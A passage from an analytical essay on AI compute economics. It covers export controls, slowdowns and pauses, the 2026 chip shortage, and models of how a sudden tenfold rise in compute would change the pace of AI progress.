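A better test would be whether the lag changes when the compute gap does. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has been roughly stable, which would explain the fairly stable lag. If the current American construction boom widens the gap, compute will look less important if the Chinese lag stays the same and more important if it grows, although leaders might also pull ahead by using better AI agents in their own research.

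### What export controls and a freeze would do

Sanderson and colleagues asked whether language models would keep improving if compute were frozen at its current level. They concluded that the models would, because some innovations make training more efficient at any scale, and that hardware controls may slow progress but can't prevent all of it. They cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example of what better training methods can achieve.

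That conclusion is hard to dispute but modest, since even very slow progress would make it true. V3 is also weak evidence about a freeze, because its developers drew on years of research by labs whose compute was growing, and Meta may have trained Llama inefficiently. Export controls likewise differ from a worldwide freeze, because they leave Chinese labs able to learn from leading labs that keep advancing. If compute stopped growing everywhere, no lab would be ahead with more chips to show what works.

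Sanderson and colleagues also classify the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, two of the largest advances they studied, as scale-dependent. Controls would therefore hold back the biggest advances more than minor ones.

The export controls seem to have helped keep Chinese labs behind the frontier, though by months rather than years. Loosening them could narrow that gap. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

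### If compute grows more slowly

A slowdown in compute growth is more likely than a complete freeze. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown would delay progress in AI agents, as measured by METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans.

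Their model has two equations:

H = F(A × T)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

H is the time horizon, A is software efficiency, T is training compute and X is experiment compute. In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective training compute. In the second, λ measures how strongly experiment compute speeds up software progress, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. The equations don't include research labour.

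If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI. Time horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at nearly constant rates up to 2025, so in this model the time horizon is proportional to a power of effective compute. They estimated the exponent at 0.454, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

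If compute grows half as fast, horizons therefore also grow half as fast, because the slowdown affects both training and software progress. A milestone that was one year away then takes two years, and one that was four years away takes eight.

A test of the power law compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after correcting for how well each model's compute was divided between model size and training data. The fit flattened somewhat for the largest models. Most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

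Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI agents reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer because agents reach 80% reliability later, so more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown.

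The forecast is sensitive to its assumptions in both directions:

| Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|
| Software progress depends only on experiment compute (main model) | Halving compute growth halves horizon growth |
| Research labour also matters and keeps growing 1.6-fold a year | Halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% |
| Software progress doesn't depend on compute | Halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 26% |
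| Extra compute lengthens horizons less and less | The delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven |

The 26% figure follows from the paper's parameters, though the paper doesn't state it. If software improves at the same rate regardless, a slowdown affects only the training half of progress. The labour check also assumes that only the number of human staff grows, at its historical rate. A sudden abundance of AIs doing research could make much more difference, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop applying if AI labour alone could drive an acceleration. In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected more investment in algorithms to partly make up for limits on compute. It also expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

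The same model implies that progress would slow sharply under the freeze Sanderson and colleagues ask about. Suppose β is 1 and software efficiency is growing 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues infer from their data. If experiment compute then stops growing, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year instead of multiplying. After five years it is about 7 times its starting value, compared with 525 times if it had kept growing 3.5-fold a year. If training compute were frozen too, the time horizon would grow only about 2.5-fold in those five years.

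Two of the paper's inputs are now out of date. It assumed that horizons double every seven months, but METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later estimates are around four months. In March 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. If horizons doubled every four months from there, they would reach one month (about 167 working hours) in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The spending projection is also more than a year old, and OpenAI's plans for 2028 may have changed.

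The faster growth in horizons also counts against the model. If horizons grew in proportion to compute, cutting the doubling time from seven months to four would have required R&D compute to grow about 11-fold a year instead of fourfold. OpenAI plans to triple its spending in 2026, which, combined with cheaper computation, would increase its R&D compute about 4.5-fold. Reinforcement learning may have given horizons a one-off boost, in which case the old relationship could return. But if AI agents are already speeding up research, software progress no longer depends on experiment compute alone.

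## Where a sudden rise in effective compute could come from

Effective compute could also rise much faster than its trend. A developer could obtain more chips, move chips from other uses, or find a way to get more out of the ones it has. The table gives rough figures for a leading developer.

| Route | Size of the rise | Time to take effect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting or buying chips | Up to 1.3-fold from one large deal, about 4-fold in a year | Months for existing chips, years for new factories | Short supply |
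| Moving chips from customers to research | At most 2-fold if research already gets half | Days to weeks | Lost revenue |
| Pooling five developers' chips | About 4-fold, compared with OpenAI alone | Months or longer | Rivalry and incompatible systems |
| A new generation of chips | 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold per chip | Years | Manufacturing |
| A better training method or better data | Occasionally 10-fold or more | Months | Someone has to find it and test it at scale |
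| The end of a pause or export control | From about 2-fold to 10-fold or more | Days to months | Chips and ideas may not have accumulated |

### Renting, buying and building

Rented chips are the quickest to obtain, but there aren't enough of them for a very large jump. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million running worldwide. Renting all the others would have increased OpenAI's compute only 9.4-fold.

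Real deals are much smaller. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 added at most 30%.

For larger increases, somebody has to build data centres and eventually chip factories. Epoch AI has estimated the lead time, or the delay between planning an expansion and using it, at different scales:

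| What the expansion requires | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

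Over the whole range, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. By the same estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. Ten times as much would cost about $150 billion. Interpolating between the rows gives a lead time of about four years for that amount.

Long lead times also slow investment. Investors who multiplied their spending by 1,000 in one step would lose an enormous amount if the returns disappointed, so Epoch AI expects them to increase spending in smaller steps and wait for the results of each. Longer construction times lengthen each wait. Epoch AI calculates that this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

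Some builders are much faster. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years is typical, and a government willing to spend heavily up front might shorten other projects. Epoch AI allows that each tenfold step might add only four months. (It compares this with eight months, not with the year it gives elsewhere.)

The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted had not appeared by mid-2026. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending that year, and the largest data centre's capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. One reason is that leading labs can increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. If two labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute and their compute grows a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as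 fast as chip production.

### The chip shortage of 2026

For much of 2026, developers could not get all the chips they were willing to pay for. By April the rent for an H100 had risen about 30% since November, and the three big memory-chip makers had already sold most of their supply for the year, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. The price of an hour on one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*.

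Demand had outgrown supply because people were using far more AI agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold. Epoch AI calls these figures highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models people are using are.

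By October, H100s on one-year contracts cost 60% more than a year earlier, so the same budget paid for over a third fewer chip-hours. Cloud companies often wanted up to 30% of a multi-year contract in advance. The Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times also describes how the shortage pushed rivals to negotiate. Although Musk had publicly criticised Anthropic, its co-founder Tom Brown visited xAI's offices in March to arrange the SpaceX deal, which could be worth up to $45 billion. Anthropic also asked Meta for chips, but Meta declined for the time being.

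New data centres arrived more slowly than their developers had promised. In 2026, companies delayed or withdrew large American projects and authorities blocked others, at least 47 in all. Analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned American projects credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. After the midterm elections in November, Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* argued that the main obstacles had shifted from getting equipment and energy to raising money and overcoming local opposition.

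The shortage showed signs of easing in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described sellers with more servers than buyers wanted. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a summary of that report, an executive had seen rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips fall by 30–40% in a few weeks. The spot price of one Blackwell chip fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of those present wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

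The easing may not reflect weak demand. UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？* reports that several rental price indices stayed fairly stable into December, so some companies may have rented chips that others needed more. But the indices draw mostly on smaller cloud companies and are a poor guide to the large ones that dominate the market. If surplus chips remain on offer, a lab with money could expand within months. SpaceX's contracts, for example, let customers leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period, which could free a large block of chips for someone else.

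### Moving chips from customers to research

A lab can increase its research compute much faster by reassigning chips it already has than by acquiring new ones. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to verify a slowdown in which AI companies keep their chips but use fewer of them to make AI more capable. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

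Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with two invented disclosures of how a company divides its compute. In the disclosure without a slowdown, capabilities research takes 66% of compute. This covers experiments, generating data, training better models and running AI agents for any of these purposes, as well as the 2% of total compute that serves customers but produces text the company later trains on. In the disclosure with a slowdown, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. A company that moved from the second division to the first would have 3.3 times as much compute for capabilities research without adding any chips.

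The size of such a jump is the new share divided by the old one, so it is largest when research starts with very little:

| Starting share for capabilities research | Rise on moving to 66% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold |
| 20% | 3.3-fold |
| 5% | 13-fold |

The 5% case comes from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group suggests that the government could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for everything else.

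Today's labs have less to gain from moving compute from customers to research. OpenAI gave about half its compute to R&D in 2025, so it could at most have doubled its R&D compute, and only by turning away every customer. Even mild rationing annoys customers. When Anthropic ran short of compute in early 2026, the software company Retool moved its AI agent to an OpenAI model because Claude was so often unavailable. A lab can free some chips with less disruption by dropping a weak product. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free compute, though it wanted that compute more for coding and business products than for research.

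A lab can also shift compute within research, from experiments to one very large training run. If OpenAI had spent 90 days training a single model on all the chips it had at the end of 2025, at 40% of peak speed, the run would have used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as many as Grok 4's training. But its chips were spread across many sites, and it would have had to stop all other work.

A single data centre may soon allow a jump nearly that large. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for 2026, could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI expected that labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grew more slowly. But each chip they moved to training would leave fewer for experiments.

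### Pooling several developers' chips

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The frontier labs at Google and Meta used perhaps 15% of the world's operating AI compute, or another 2.4 million. A project that combined all five would have had at most about 6.4 million, nearly four times as much as OpenAI alone.

The world's total compute would stay the same, but the combined project could use it better. Five labs that keep their methods secret must often run the same experiments, which a single project would need to run only once. It could also put more chips into its largest training run than any of the five could alone.

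Combining the chips would be difficult. Google designs its own processors, Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's, and OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's, so engineers would have to adapt each lab's software to the others' hardware. Small experiments could run at separate sites, but a single training run needs fast connections between its chips. The companies also compete for the same customers and staff. A merger would therefore probably need government backing. The AI Futures Project mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the US president powers over industry for national defence, as one possible way to control the supply of compute.

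### Better chips and better methods

New generations of chips have brought large but gradual improvements. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, Nvidia's A100 performs about 0.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the H100 about 10¹⁵ and a Blackwell chip about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. By its estimate, the computing power of the largest training systems grows about 160-fold between the one used for GPT-4 in 2022 and the Abilene system in 2026. Each chip is about eight times as fast, and the system uses about 19 times as many.

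A much better chip could spread quickly, because most of the world's AI chips are new. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old. If factories made the same number of chips the following year, but each was ten times as powerful, the stock would grow 7.7-fold, to about 150 million H100-equivalents. It would grow only 1.7-fold if the chips were no more powerful than before.

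No recent generation of chips has come close to a tenfold improvement. Factories also need time to produce a new design in quantity. A faster processor helps little if its memory can't supply data fast enough. Changes in how developers use existing chips take effect sooner. For example, a lab can get about twice as many operations from a modern chip by training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, if the model still learns as well. However, it can only make this switch once.

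A better training method can also raise effective compute on existing chips. By some estimates, the Transformer and the reinforcement-learning techniques behind reasoning models each cut the compute needed by a factor of ten or more, but innovations this large are rare. Their benefits also took time, because researchers had to test them, adjust them and train new models. Better data could also cause a sudden jump, especially in a skill that earlier training data barely covered.

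A lab behind the frontier can also raise its effective compute suddenly by copying a leader. If it obtained several years of the leader's secret improvements at once, by hiring the leader's staff or by theft, it might gain more than it could from any one discovery. The leader's own effective compute would not change.

### The end of a pause or an export control

If governments pause AI development, chips and ideas may accumulate during the pause, and developers may use them all at once when it ends. People who make this overhang argument worry that a pause would replace gradual progress with a sudden jump.

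Suppose a government bans training runs larger than today's for two years but restricts nothing else. Labs keep buying chips to serve customers, and the number they own triples each year. Researchers keep testing ideas on small models, and software efficiency also triples each year. When the ban ends, a lab has nine times as many chips and methods nine times as efficient, so the effective compute of its largest run could rise 81-fold.

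Without the ban, labs might have made the same progress over two years. The overhang argument is therefore more about how fast AI improves after the pause than how far it gets. The lab would also need time to catch up, because a large final training run takes months and a careful developer would first test its new methods at intermediate sizes.

One reply to the argument is that chips won't accumulate so fast, because manufacturers make fewer when they expect less demand. If nobody is allowed to train larger models, developers need fewer chips for training, and investors may doubt that today's models will ever earn enough to pay for more data centres. Manufacturers already face this risk. In November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that several of them were counting on the same few AI companies to buy their output, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated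 expectations*.

But output would probably take a while to fall. Micron, a big memory maker, had already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for its 2027 financial year. Factories and data centres under construction when the pause began could still open during it. Customers would still want to use existing models and, judging by the 2026 shortage, could use many more chips. A one-year pause might therefore hardly affect the chip supply, while a pause of five or ten years could greatly reduce it.

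Ideas may also accumulate more slowly than before, because small tests can mislead. Without large runs, researchers would end up with a long list of candidates and not know which ones to trust. They would have to sort through the list after the ban, one round of tests at a time. If chips and software efficiency each grew only 1.5-fold a year in the example, effective compute would rise about fivefold at the end of the ban instead of 81-fold.

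How much effective compute accumulates during a pause depends on what the pause forbids. A ban on only the largest training runs would leave most experiments untouched, so software could keep improving. A stricter rule that all compute must be used to serve customers would stop most research. The AI Futures Project warns that even then, companies might generate training data for later use, and engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

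The size of the jump also depends on whether the limit is a percentage or a fixed amount. Suppose a lab with 100 units of compute gives 20 of them to capabilities research at the start of a slowdown, and its total grows to 300 by the end. If the rule limits research to 20% of compute, research ends the slowdown with 60 units. Lifting the rule and returning to a 66% share gives it 198, a 3.3-fold jump. If the rule instead fixes research at 20 units, the jump to 198 is nearly tenfold. A percentage limit therefore allows more progress during the slowdown but leads to a smaller jump afterwards.

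The AI Futures Project expects this problem to be worse for international agreements, which could last for years or decades. It calls the unused compute "dry tinder" that could lead to extremely rapid progress if an agreement collapsed. Several proposals for slowing AI would instead use those chips for other work. IFP, an American think tank, suggests giving companies incentives to move compute and talent to safer activities, such as serving customers and developing new applications, if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. This would reduce the economic cost of a slowdown, but it would also give companies a reason to keep buying chips that they could later switch to research.

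Ending an export control would help only the developers it had restricted. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 matches an H100 in peak arithmetic, so the three million H200s that CFR considered would raise China's total to about 5 million, 2.5 times as many. Nvidia would have to make and deliver the chips first, and Chinese companies would divide them among many uses. A single favoured lab's compute could grow far more than 2.5-fold, while most other labs gained little.

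### Why the route matters

A developer's prospects after a tenfold rise in effective compute can depend heavily on where the rise came from. A developer with ten times as many chips can train a model with ten times the FLOP and still run ten times as many experiments and research agents as before. It can also serve more customers, whose payments help finance the next expansion.

If the second developer has found a training method that saves 90% of the compute, its next model may be as good as the first developer's. But it has no extra chips for experiments or agents, and if experiments have to be close to the size of the largest training runs to be convincing, it can't run more of them than before. It could free chips for research by training a smaller model that matches its old one and takes less compute to run, but then it would give up some or all of the gain in capability.

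The second developer's tenfold figure may also hold only at certain scales. Extra chips add the same FLOP at any scale, but the developer still has to find ways to use them well.

A lab can also increase the compute for one activity by taking it from another. Moving chips from serving customers to research allows more experiments and training but reduces revenue, so the lab may not be able to sustain it. Moving chips from experiments to a final training run produces a better model now but gives up discoveries that would have improved later models.

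The source of the increase also affects who benefits. When a lab rents chips in a shortage, its rivals have fewer to rent. Cheaper hardware and published methods reach everyone. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, they let more developers afford to train a model of a given quality, and they let each developer train a better model with the same money. The largest investors may therefore keep their lead even as others reach the capabilities those investors had earlier. A secret method helps only the lab that has it, until others copy or rediscover it.

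## What a tenfold jump in compute would do to the pace of progress

Suppose a developer gets ten times as many chips overnight and divides them among training, experiments and research agents in the same proportions as before. It can do ten times as much training a day, but ten times the experiments probably won't produce ten times as many useful discoveries. With the illustrative values used below, the developer's progress is ten times as fast at first. Its later pace depends mainly on whether its supply of chips keeps growing. If it never gets another chip, its pace settles at about 6 times what it would have been with its old supply frozen. If its compute keeps growing as usual, its pace falls back almost to normal within two years, and it ends up about 1.4 years ahead of where it would have been.

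### Why the usual formula misleads after a jump

The usual formula for effective compute multiplies software efficiency by training compute. Models that forecast AI progress often define training compute as all the FLOP a developer has used for training so far. This definition works well while everything grows steadily, but it works poorly when compute changes suddenly.

Letting total FLOP grow ten times as fast once the new chips arrive is a better way to model the jump than multiplying the past total by ten. Multiplying the total would make the developer's best model improve tenfold in effective compute before the new chips had trained anything. Faster growth avoids this, but the formula still applies every new method to all the old FLOP, as if a discovery made today could improve a training run that finished last year.

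The second error is easiest to see with small numbers. Suppose a developer has accumulated 100 units of training compute and normally adds 20 a month. At the start of this month, its researchers find a method that makes training 10% more efficient.

| Training compute added this month | Gain by the usual formula | Gain if only new FLOP benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units (a tenfold cut) | 12.2 | 2.2 |
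| 20 units (normal) | 32 | 22 |
| 200 units (a tenfold rise) | 230 | 220 |

In each row, 10 units of the usual formula's gain come from counting old FLOP at the efficiency of newer methods. That is a small share of the gain after a rise in compute, but most of it after a cut. By the usual formula, the rise speeds up progress 7.2-fold and the cut slows it only 2.6-fold. If each FLOP counts at the efficiency of the methods in use when the developer spent it, the pace of progress changes tenfold in both cases.

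The equation for this second way of counting is

dE/dt = A × F

where E is effective compute, A is software efficiency and F is the training compute the developer spends per year. The pace of progress is the growth rate of E, which is A × F / E. When compute and software both grow steadily, this E stays proportional to the usual one, so the two methods agree about past trends and disagree only about sudden changes.

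The equation treats training as a single run that never ends, but developers sometimes start a new model from scratch and lose the benefit of their earlier FLOP. Starting again takes much less time with ten times the chips and much more time with a tenth of them, so the equation probably understates the effects of both.

### How software responds

Software efficiency also changes after the jump, because the developer can run more experiments. The equation for this is the one Whitfill and colleagues use to forecast time horizons, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes as a growth rate:

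(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × X^λ × A^(−β)

Here θ is a constant and X is research effort, which for now means the compute used for experiments and research agents. As before, λ is how strongly research effort affects software progress, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, ten times the research compute makes software improve about 4 times (10^0.6) as fast. Each time software efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls by 43% unless research effort rises. These values of λ and β are illustrative, but consistent with some of the historical estimates. If compute grows fivefold a year, the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency settles at 0.75 (λ/β) times that of compute, so software efficiency grows 3.3-fold a year. This is close to the threefold estimate for pre-training but well below Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold for all training.

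Nobody knows the true values with confidence. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill blame much of the disagreement about software-driven acceleration on flawed data and models, including estimates made with this equation.

### If compute then stops growing

To find the long-run effect of the jump, compare two developers that have both stopped adding chips, one of which has k times as many as the other. Dividing the equation for effective compute by the one for software shows how much effective compute each developer gains as its software improves:

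dE/dA = F × A^β / (θ × X^λ)

Adding up these gains, and ignoring the small amount of effective compute each developer started with, gives

E ≈ F × A^(1+β) / ((1+β) × θ × X^λ)

Suppose both developers have reached the same E. The one with more chips has k times the F and k times the X, so its A must be k^((λ−1)/(1+β)) times the other developer's. With k = 10 and the illustrative values, this factor is 0.6. The developer with more chips has therefore reached the same capability with software only 60% as efficient, because it got there sooner and relied more on compute.

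Its pace is A × F / E. With ten times the training compute and 0.6 times the software efficiency, it moves 6 times as fast as the other developer did at the same capability. In general, the long-run speed-up is

N = k^((β+λ)/(1+β))

If β is very large, software hardly improves no matter what the developer does, so progress depends only on FLOP and N approaches k. If β is close to zero, improvements barely get harder to find, so software drives progress in the long run and N approaches k^λ, the speed-up in research.

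The table gives N for a tenfold jump with other values.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 | β = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| λ = 0.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| λ = 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

The result depends less on these values than one might expect, because the extra training compute helps in every case. Smaller jumps have much smaller effects. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, doubling a developer's compute makes progress 1.7 times as fast in the long run, and a deal that adds 30% makes it only 1.2 times as fast.

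The speed-up takes a while to settle at 6. At first, all the effective compute from before the jump still counts, and the new chips add to it ten times as fast. The next table shows the two developers' progress through three successive tenfold gains in effective compute. Both developers' compute grew fivefold a year until the jump.

| Gain in effective compute | Time with the old chips | Time with ten times the chips | Speed-up |
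|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 19 months | 2.5 months | 7.5 |
| Second tenfold | 4.6 years | 9 months | 6.2 |
| Third tenfold | 12.7 years | 2.1 years | 6.0 |

Both developers slow down as improvements get harder to find, so the speed-up of 6 compares two declining rates. It doesn't mean progress stays 6 times as fast as today. A developer whose compute kept growing fivefold a year, without any jump, would make each tenfold gain in about 10 months. It would overtake the developer with the one-off jump after about 2.2 years.

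### The estimate of a sixfold slowdown

The published estimate of about 6 comes from an online analysis of the opposite case, in which a company loses 90% of its R&D compute. The analysis uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model simulates how AI gradually takes over AI research and how the supply of chips limits what the automated researchers can do.

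The analysis compares two scenarios in which compute and human labour stop growing when AI reaches a certain milestone. In one of them, compute also falls to a tenth of its level at that moment, with equal percentage cuts to experiments, research agents and final training runs. The cut makes reaching the next milestone take about 6 times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. At the median settings, the slowdown varies only from 5.2 to about 6 times, depending on how capable AI is when the cut comes.

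The illustrative values of λ and β reproduce the median of 6, but other pairs would too, so the match isn't independent support for the median. The published interval is more informative. If λ equals β, the return to research is 1, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues estimate. The formula then gives a change of 3.7 times if both are 0.4 and 7.7 times if both are 0.8, and this range covers nearly the whole interval.

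Most of the uncertainty in the simulations comes from not knowing how fast software is currently improving. The next most important input is how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute, which the model's developers estimated by polling AI researchers. They describe some of the model's parameters as grounded in data and the rest as intuitive guesses. One of them trusts the model's forecast of when automation would arrive more than its forecast of how fast AI would improve afterward. The interval of 3.5 to 8 reflects uncertainty about the parameters but not the possibility that the equations are wrong.

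### If compute keeps growing

A developer that suddenly gets ten times the chips would probably keep buying more. If its compute continues to grow fivefold a year from the new level, tenfold growth takes ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4, years. The jump therefore puts the developer 1.4 years ahead of its old schedule, and it stays that far ahead.

Software takes time to catch up with the extra compute. It eventually becomes 10^(λ/β), or 5.6, times as efficient as it would have been at the same date without the jump. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this kind of adjustment is fast when compute is growing quickly, with a half-life of months. With the illustrative values, the half-life is about 9 months. The next table shows the whole path, compared with the same developer at the same date without the jump.

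| Time since the jump | Pace of progress | Software efficiency | Effective compute | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.0 times | 1.3 times | 3.2 times | 5 months |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.6 times | 15 times | 12 months |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 3.7 times | 29 times | 14 months |
| 2 years | 1.1 times | 4.9 times | 45 times | 16 months |
| Long run | 1.0 times | 5.6 times | 56 times | 17 months |

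The developer gains most of its lead in the first six months. If software kept improving at its old rate, the first tenfold gain in effective compute would take under 3 months instead of about 10. Faster software progress shortens this to a little over 2 months. The pace then falls quickly, because the developer is now adding to a much larger amount of effective compute. Progress stays more than 3 times as fast as normal for only about eight weeks.

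Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot study in which METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how likely the growth of effective compute was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. A single jump in chips would push growth past that rate, but keeping it there would take a continuing cause, such as AI speeding up research.

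A 56-fold lead in effective compute is 1.75 orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude adds 9 to 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead is worth 16 to 26 points. This fits with the 1.4 years gained, since the frontier normally advances about 20 points in that time.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by about one human standard deviation, roughly the distance from an average test-taker to one who beats 84% of the others. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams written for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's successive reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 improved by similar steps in competitive programming and on the AIME mathematics contest. By this rough conversion, the jump eventually puts the developer's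 models nearly two standard deviations ahead of where they would have been.

The lead lasts only if compute stays above its old path. Suppose the developer has just bought its next 17 months of chips early and buys no more until the old path catches up. At that point it is still about six months ahead, with 3.9 times the effective compute and 1.8 times the software efficiency it would otherwise have had. But from then on it has no more chips than it would have had anyway. The effective compute it accumulated early becomes a shrinking part of the total, its software advantage shrinks as further improvements get harder to find, and the lead gradually disappears.

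### Why a rise may not mirror a cut

The formula gives the same factor for a tenfold rise and a tenfold cut, so it implies that if losing 90% of its compute would make a company 6 times slower, ten times the compute would make it 6 times faster. But past a certain point, more of one input may help much less than an equal reduction would hurt. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* makes a similar inference about labour, and the main objection to it is the same.

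The number of researchers is the most obvious reason. If staff numbers stay fixed, extra experiments need people to design them and interpret the results. To allow for this, let m be the factor by which research effort changes. The long-run formula becomes

N = k^(β/(1+β)) × m^(1/(1+β))

The first term is the effect of the extra training compute, and the second is the effect of faster research. With β = 0.8 and k = 10, the first term is 2.8, so progress would become 2.8 times as fast in the long run even if researchers learned nothing from the extra experiments.

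The CES formula, which allows researchers and compute to be imperfect substitutes, gives values for m. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, ten times the compute multiplies research effort by 2.8, while a tenth of the compute divides it by 3.6. Progress becomes 4.9 times faster after the rise and 5.7 times slower after the cut. With ρ = −0.4, it becomes 4.6 times faster or 6.1 times slower. In the extreme case, where every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and can't use more, it becomes 2.8 times faster or 10 times slower. The asymmetry is modest unless researchers and chips are very poor substitutes, because fixed staff hold back experiments much more than they hold back training.

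A shortage of ideas, like the one a leading NanoGPT contestant described, would also reduce the effect of a rise in compute. Frontier labs have a long list of experiments waiting for chips, and they would use the first extra chips on good ones. But a tenfold increase might exhaust the list. Training could also run short of data, since a much larger run needs more text or practice problems to make good use of its compute.

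It also takes time to put new chips to use. Losing chips has an immediate effect, but a company that gains them has to connect them, adapt its software and find faults that appear only at larger scale. Even with working chips, a developer needs time to train its next model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes instant transitions. If compute would have grown fivefold a year anyway, each month of set-up shortens the final lead by about a month. After six months, compute on the old path would already have reached 2.2 times its original level, so the tenfold supply would be only 4.5 times the trend level. The final lead would fall from 17 months to 11.

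Scale-dependent methods have the opposite effect. In the extreme min(A, T) case, a tenfold increase in training compute can have the same effect as an increase of up to a hundredfold. But dependence on scale would also make a cut in compute more harmful, so it amplifies both changes without necessarily making the effect of a rise larger than that of a cut.

When AI agents do some of the research, a change in compute also changes the size of the research workforce. After a rise, a developer can run more agents, so its fixed human staff limits progress less. After a cut, it keeps its human researchers but loses many of its agents. The size of these effects depends on how much of the research AI can do.

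### Before and after AI takes over research

The AI Futures Model divides AI progress into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, becoming an "Automated Coder". In the second, it develops "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. This stage ends when AI has the taste of the best human researcher and can replace the whole research staff. In the third, AI keeps improving itself beyond that level.

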